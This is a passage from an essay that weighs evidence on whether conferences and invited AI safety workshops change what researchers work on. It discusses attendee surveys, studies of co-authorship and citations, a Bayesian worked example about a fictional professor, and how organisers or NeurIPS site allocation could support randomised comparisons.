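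The groups also differed from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 of the movement's events in the previous six months, against 3.1 for the others, and said they knew 12.9 people in it well, against 4.9. One group also seems to have been largely students and the other largely older professionals, so it is hard to assume that they would have changed alike without the conference.

A small study can also miss a real effect. In the discussion of *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, a reader cited a calculation by a colleague, Willem Sleegers, that the survey had only about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 on its answer scales. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 200 people in each group. A difference of 0.2 is not trivial, because it could mean that one attendee in five had moved up a level, say from reading the movement's forum monthly to reading it weekly. The calculation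 doesn't account for the same people answering twice, and since their answers were very stable, the real chance was probably higher. The study is decent evidence against large average changes but not against small ones.

The survey is even weaker evidence about rare changes. Base had noticed that three outcomes stood out among the replies from the previous year's Australian conference, while the rest were good but unremarkable. If the 2023 event had transformed three people's careers, a random sample of 15% of attendees, about the share the survey covered, would miss all three about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). CEA's events team replied that it aims mainly for such cases, not for changes in average engagement. That may well be right, but a survey of this size could hardly have provided evidence against their view.

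Readers also proposed a lottery, in which organisers would accept more people than they had room for and turn some away at random. One reader objected that those turned away may feel rejected and drift away from the movement. The difference between the two groups would then include the harm of missing a conference that one's friends attended, so it would overstate what would be lost if nobody held the conference at all.

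### What a funder asked

A funder can ask people already in a field what brought them there. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety, surveyed about 200 people, most of whom worked on or were interested in problems that could affect the very long-term future, including AI risk. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, reports that when respondents named the biggest influences on them, about 40% of the credit went to organisations, 30% to conversations with particular people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to local groups and discussion forums.

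This breakdown has no separate entry for conferences. CEA was among the organisations with the most credit, but it does more than run conferences, and some of the conversations probably took place at conferences and others in offices or on the phone. Bostrom's writings also ranked among the strongest influences. Rose thinks that most of the influences the survey recorded date from 2015 to 2018, the years after the Puerto Rico meeting and the publication of *Superintelligence*. The high ranking of Bostrom's writings therefore fits the suspicion that the book caused some of the change that people credit to the meeting. It doesn't prove this, because respondents may remember a book more easily than the person who told them to read it.

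The survey mostly went to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers already knew and thought promising. Rose describes the data as mainly "success stories", with very little about people who started towards this work and then gave up. If a conference drew ten people into the field and put off twenty others, the survey could include only the ten. Respondents first heard of these ideas at an average age of 20, well before most could have expected an invitation to a workshop for leading researchers.

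## From the evidence to a verdict on a particular meeting

Even without a comparison group, people who believe that one of these AI safety meetings shifted the field can appeal to research on other conferences, and argue that if conferences have measurable effects, this one must have had them too. That argument needs five premises:

1. Meetings change what the people who attend them do.
2. The effects that researchers measured at other conferences also occur at a small meeting by invitation.
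3. Those effects include changes in what attendees work on.
4. Changes among attendees add up to a change in the field.
5. The field would not have changed in the same way without the meeting.

To see how well the argument holds up, imagine a two-day workshop on alignment for 100 invited researchers.

### Do meetings have effects?

The premise that conferences have an effect is fairly safe, provided that "effect" means a few more co-authors or citations. A single hidden flaw could not explain all the results, because a storm determined who missed the political science meeting, a lottery determined who shared a room at Harvard, and a timetable determined which computer science talks clashed. The evidence does have weaknesses. The best natural experiment rests on one cancelled meeting, and the result of the Harvard room lottery passed only a lenient test of significance. Journals also prefer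 to publish studies that find something, so the true effects may be smaller than the published ones, but they probably aren't zero.

### From 4,000 people to 100

It is much harder to say how large the effect would be at the workshop. Campos and colleagues estimated the effect of the 2012 cancellation for pairs of participants and for individuals, and the two estimates give very different predictions for a small meeting.

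A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2). The cancellation lowered the chance that any given pair would later write together by about 7.4 in a million. If the workshop raised that chance by the same amount, it would produce about 0.04 extra pairs of co-authors, or one pair for every 27 such workshops. But the cancellation also lowered the share of people who later wrote with another participant by 2.4 percentage points. If the workshop raised that share by the same amount, 2.4 more people would write with another participant, which is about 1.2 pairs.

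| How the estimate is scaled | Estimated effect | Result for 100 attendees |
|---|---|---|
| By pair, all participants | 7.4 per million pairs | 0.04 pairs |
| By pair, participants in the same theme | 165 per million pairs | 0.8 pairs |
| By person | 2.4 per 100 people | 2.4 people, or about 1.2 pairs |

The predictions differ because each person in the 2012 programme had 4,202 possible partners, and each person at the workshop would have 99. Scaling by pair assumes that someone with about 1/42 as many possible partners gains about 1/42 as many collaborations, while scaling by person assumes that the number of possible partners makes no difference.

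Which figure is closer to the truth depends on what stops people from collaborating. The pair figure is better if few people suit one another, because a smaller meeting then offers fewer matches. The person figure is better if the limit is time, because nobody can have a proper conversation with more than a few dozen people in two days, however many attend. The same-theme figure is a reasonable compromise, because everyone at the workshop would share a subject. All three figures are small, and they come from a discipline in which the average participant had published only 1.3 papers in the previous five years.

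The Gordon conferences are a better model for a workshop. They are about the same size, with one theme and a single track, so everyone hears the same talks. The organisers also schedule informal afternoon activities so that people meet. Chai and Freeman estimate that attending led to about 0.1 extra joint papers a year for each person who had never written with another attendee. For 100 such people, that would be up to five papers a year, since each paper has at least two of them as authors. This would be a modest share of their work, because these biologists were each publishing more than three papers a year.

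Chai and Freeman also found that attending raised citations from new citers by 28.4% among people whom nobody at the conference had cited before. On the scale they used, that is a little over a quarter of a citation a year for somebody starting from zero. They warn that their findings may hold only for small, specialised events, where people share interests and a vocabulary. This makes the findings less useful for studying large conventions, but it helps the case for the workshop.

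The comparison is still imperfect. A Gordon conference lasts a week, and the estimates of its effects assume that distance from the venue is a valid instrument. AI safety researchers may also have less to gain, because many of them already know one another and work for a few organisations in the same cities. Campos and colleagues found that collaborations were most likely to survive the cancellation when both authors worked at large institutions. But organisers who invite people from outside the field, as the first Alignment Workshop did, may bring together pairs who would otherwise rarely have met.

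### Do attendees change what they work on?

Even five extra joint papers a year would not show that anyone had changed research direction. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the evidence on talks suggests that people mostly pick up ideas close to their own work.

A defender of the workshop can reply that alignment may be close to what many machine learning researchers already do. A biochemist who moves from antibiotic resistance to implants has to learn new laboratory methods, but a researcher who trains language models to follow instructions can use much the same tools to study when they don't. A short meeting might therefore be enough to prompt a move into alignment, even though the judges' economics course took two weeks.

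This is a good reply, but it weakens the claim that the field would not have changed without the meeting. If researchers can take up alignment easily, a preprint, a colleague or a frightening conversation with a chatbot might also prompt them to do so.

### From attendees to the field

If five of the 100 attendees take up alignment because of the workshop, a field of 1,000 researchers grows by half a percent. The growth may be smaller if the newcomers win grants and recruit students that would otherwise have gone to other alignment researchers.

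The usual answer is that people at invited meetings have more influence than the average researcher. A professor who moves into alignment may supervise students in the field for twenty years. An attendee who runs a grant programme can do even more. If she moves $10 million into alignment and a researcher costs $200,000 a year (both figures invented), she pays for 50 researcher-years, as much work as the five newcomers would do in ten years.

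But then the claim depends on what one or two powerful people decided, and the average effect of conferences on co-authorship is almost no evidence about that. Anyone who makes the claim has to name these people and find evidence about them. Established scientists tend to change their own research least, so it is more promising to look for effects on funding and students.

### Would it have happened anyway?

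The last premise is the hardest to defend, because AI safety was growing quickly for other reasons. But a meeting can also make a difference by making something happen sooner. If the workshop lets a programme employing 50 people start six months earlier, it may add 25 person-years of research. Six months could matter a lot while AI systems are changing this fast. Defenders of a meeting would do better to claim that it sped up a change, and to estimate by how much, than to claim that the change would never have happened without it.

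The premises also have to be true together. A reader might be 95% sure that meetings have effects, and 80% sure that, if so, the effects carry over to the workshop. Given both, she might think it 50% likely that attendees changed direction, then 40% likely that this was enough to change the field, and then 40% likely that nothing else would have changed it. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that all five premises are true. A more generous reader, who gives each step 90%, would still reach only 59%. General research on conferences can't settle whether the workshop changed the field, so the verdict has to depend on evidence about the workshop itself.

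### Rare encounters

The possibility of rare, very valuable encounters is a better argument for large claims about meetings than average effects are. Emmanuelle Charpentier, a microbiologist, and Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist, met at a conference in Puerto Rico in 2011 and agreed to work together on Cas9, a protein that bacteria use to cut the DNA of viruses. In 2012 they showed that scientists could direct it to cut DNA at a chosen place, which led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR and, in 2020, to a Nobel Prize. A study of co-authorship at that conference would have counted them as one extra pair. If a few such encounters account for most of the value of conferences, an average that counts every pair equally will miss it.

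Citation and co-authorship data also don't capture a conference's effects on funding and on which subjects seem legitimate. A donor may decide over dinner to fund a neglected subject, or a head of department may go home believing that alignment is a respectable thesis topic, and neither has to write a paper. Studies of citations, co-authorship or talks can even miss how researchers hear about new work. A French epigeneticist told Chai and Freeman about first hearing of microRNAs, small molecules that help to control genes, in a train station on the way to a conference, long before anyone had published on them.

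These points are correct, but people choose the examples after they know the outcome. Chai and Freeman quote a 2013 estimate that the United States alone holds about 25,000 professional research conferences a year. Suppose that each has 100 participants and that one visit in a million leads to a breakthrough (invented figures). Conferences would then produce two or three breakthroughs a year, or about fifty success stories in two decades, but the chance that any particular conference had produced one would be 1 in 10,000. The stories may be a good reason to keep holding conferences, but they give almost no support to the claim that a given workshop changed its field.

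The CRISPR story is also less clear than it looks. Doudna had studied CRISPR for years before the conference, and Charpentier was already looking for someone to work out how the protein functioned, so neither changed subject. Virginijus Šikšnys and his colleagues in Vilnius independently reached much the same result and published it in September 2012, less than three months after Doudna and Charpentier. Without the conversation in Puerto Rico, other people might have won the prize, but CRISPR gene editing would probably have arrived at about the same time.

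Defenders of a workshop can avoid the problem of choosing afterwards by naming the encounter so that others can check it. Anyone who says that "connections made at the meeting" transformed AI safety should be able to say who met, what they did next and what they had planned to do before the meeting. Musk's gift after the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting is a good candidate for this kind of check, because it has a date and an amount.

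### How far evidence should move a reader

The rule for updating odds that underlies hoop tests and smoking guns can also show how much such evidence should change someone's mind. Marta, a fictional professor of machine learning, attended a workshop in late February 2023 and by the summer was running her first alignment project. ChatGPT had come out three months before the workshop and GPT-4 came out two weeks after it, and either could also explain the project. So suppose a reader starts by giving a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, that the workshop was the reason. This figure and all the probabilities below are invented.

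First, the organiser says that the workshop brought Marta into the field. If this is true, the organiser would say it 95% of the time. But the organiser would also say it 90% of the time if she had switched because of ChatGPT, because organisers are proud of their events, have funders to satisfy and see only part of Marta's life. The odds rise by a factor of 1.06 (95 ÷ 90), and the probability goes from 20% to 21%. If the organiser were equally likely to say it in both cases, the probability would stay at 20%, however sincere the organiser was.

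An organiser's denial that the workshop played any part is more informative. An organiser would deny it 5% of the time if the workshop was the reason and 10% of the time if it was not, so the odds halve and the probability drops to 11%.

Next, suppose a historian finds two documents. In a grant report from three days before the workshop, Marta lists her plans for the next two years, and alignment is not among them. In an email from the week after, she asks her department to let a new student drop one of those plans and work on alignment instead. If the workshop was the reason, the chance of finding such a pair might be 30%, since people often leave no such trail. If something else was the reason, Marta could have changed her plans in almost any week that year, so the chance of finding the change in that week might be 3%. The documents therefore raise the odds that the workshop was the reason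 tenfold, which takes the probability from 20% to 71%.

The email is strong evidence mainly because of the dates. If it were from April, it would also fit a decision that Marta made after seeing GPT-4, and the 3% would have to be much higher. If she had mentioned a particular talk in the email, the probability would rise further.

The calculation only works if the historian chose Marta before looking at her papers. Suppose the historian instead searches the files of all 100 attendees for anybody whose plans changed that week. If the workshop influenced nobody and each attendee had a 1% chance of changing plans that week anyway, the historian would still have a 63% chance of finding at least one change (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Finding one could therefore multiply the odds that the workshop influenced somebody by at most 1.6, which would raise a 20% probability to at most about 28%. The historian should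 count all the changes and compare the total with the number in an ordinary week.

### Studies that organisers could run

Organisers could collect much better evidence than this, often at little cost. Chai and Freeman note that many conferences judge their success by short surveys and never follow up on what attendees did. They suggest combining attendance lists with publication records. That would help, but attendance lists alone don't show what attendees would have done without the conference, so organisers should also keep records of the people who did not come.

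The most convincing design is a lottery among borderline applicants. Suppose a workshop has 100 places. The organisers accept 60 people they are sure they want and draw lots among the next 80 for the remaining 40 places. They compare all 40 winners, including any who don't attend, with the 40 losers. The organisers don't have to reject an obvious choice or admit an unsuitable applicant. As a precedent, researchers evaluated CeMENT, a mentoring workshop for women who are assistant professors of economics, with a randomised trial that followed the women's publications and grants. Campos and colleagues compare the workshop to a small conference.

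One such lottery would be too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. If 20% of the losers later publish on alignment, the share among the winners would have to reach nearly 50% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 30%, organisers would need about 290 people in each group, or seven to eight workshops of this size. The result would apply to borderline applicants, who may gain more or less than the strongest ones. The effect would also look smaller if losers heard about the workshop from winners.

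Organisers who cannot allocate places at a meeting by lottery could still assign tables at random, to test whether conversations change what people work on. For example, if five attendees study how to detect deception in AI systems, the organisers could seat one at each of five tables chosen at random from ten, then assign everyone else to tables at random. If the people seated with them later do more work on deception than people at the other five tables, the conversations probably influenced them. The Harvard and Scialog studies came close to this design, but their organisers wanted to create teams rather than learn whether people changed subject.

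Invitees who want to come but cannot, because a visa arrives late or an airline cancels a flight, make a better comparison group than people who declined because they were not interested. Visa refusals depend partly on an applicant's nationality, income and career stage, so it would be best to compare people from the same country at a similar career stage. A single workshop might lose only a handful of people this way, so organisers would have to combine records from many events. Privacy concerns blocked a similar comparison at the Gordon conferences, but a line on the application form asking for consent to follow-up research would remove most of that difficulty.

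Finally, organisers should decide how to measure a change of topic before the meeting, because the result can depend on how finely a database divides subjects and how long the researchers wait. Trying five sets of categories and four time periods gives them twenty ways to look for an effect. With twenty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. These tests would overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%. Publishing one measure, one period and one comparison group in advance solves this. Organisers could also ask every applicant to list next year's projects on the application form, before anyone knows who will get a place. Those forms would give future historians the kind of dated evidence they had for Marta, for both accepted and rejected applicants.

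### The several sites of NeurIPS

Large conferences sometimes create comparison groups by accident. In July 2025 NeurIPS (2025) announced that it would add a second site in Mexico City to its main one in San Diego that December, because attendance had risen sharply and some people had trouble getting visas. The main programme would be the same at both. NeurIPS (2025) also endorsed EurIPS, an independent meeting in Copenhagen where researchers could also present their accepted NeurIPS papers. Researchers could ask whether people who went to the same site later cited one another, wrote together or moved towards one another's topics more than people who went to different sites.

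Comparing the 2025 sites is a weak experiment because people were not assigned to them at random. NeurIPS gave priority in Mexico City to authors who could not travel to San Diego, so participants there would have differed in nationality and probably in funding. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, describes EurIPS as a response to the difficulties some researchers face because the conference is usually held in North America. *Some thoughts on the train back from EurIPS 2025* (2025) lists one attendee's reasons for preferring a European meeting, including family, visas, money, the climate and a liking for smaller venues. People who choose a small venue may be those who most want to make new contacts.

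The sites also differed greatly in size. NeurIPS counted roughly 24,500 registrations for San Diego and 463 for Mexico City. It planned about 240 posters for Mexico City and streamed the main programme there. Some authors may have presented the same paper in both San Diego and Copenhagen. Because everyone at the sites attended a conference, the comparison could show the effect of meeting one crowd instead of another, but not the effect of staying at home.

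The 2026 conference could be much more useful. It takes place in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris between 6 and 13 December, according to a NeurIPS newsletter (2026). In August the organisers described a process for allocating places that they call "experimental" (NeurIPS, 2026). They ask authors which site they prefer, and if a site fills up, they allocate its poster places partly at random, while also considering need and preference. Researchers could compare two authors with the same preference and need, one of whom got Paris and the other Atlanta, and see whether each moved towards the work presented at their site.

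Authors can't move their poster to another site, so papers stay in their allocated groups, but authors can change who travels. The NeurIPS organisers tell co-authors on the *Author Registration* page to agree on who will present, and anyone who can't come may cancel or buy a virtual pass. Researchers should therefore classify papers by allocated site, regardless of who attended, and report an intention-to-treat effect.

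Researchers could use the waiting list to answer the more basic question of whether attending matters at all. In-person places for the general public in Sydney and Atlanta have sold out, and the organisers said they would offer any that become free to people on a waiting list. They said they would partly randomise its order but give some weight to people's original positions, so people who registered earlier are more likely to get an offer. Those people are probably keener, and keener people may find more collaborators anyway. Researchers would therefore have to compare people who received an offer with people who did not among those who started at about the same position, because only the random part of the ordering separates them.

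A test at a conference of this size would be a poor guide to the effects of a workshop of 100 people. But it could provide the first direct evidence on whether attending a meeting changes what researchers work on, if NeurIPS keeps the original waiting lists, the weights and the results of each draw, and lets researchers use them.
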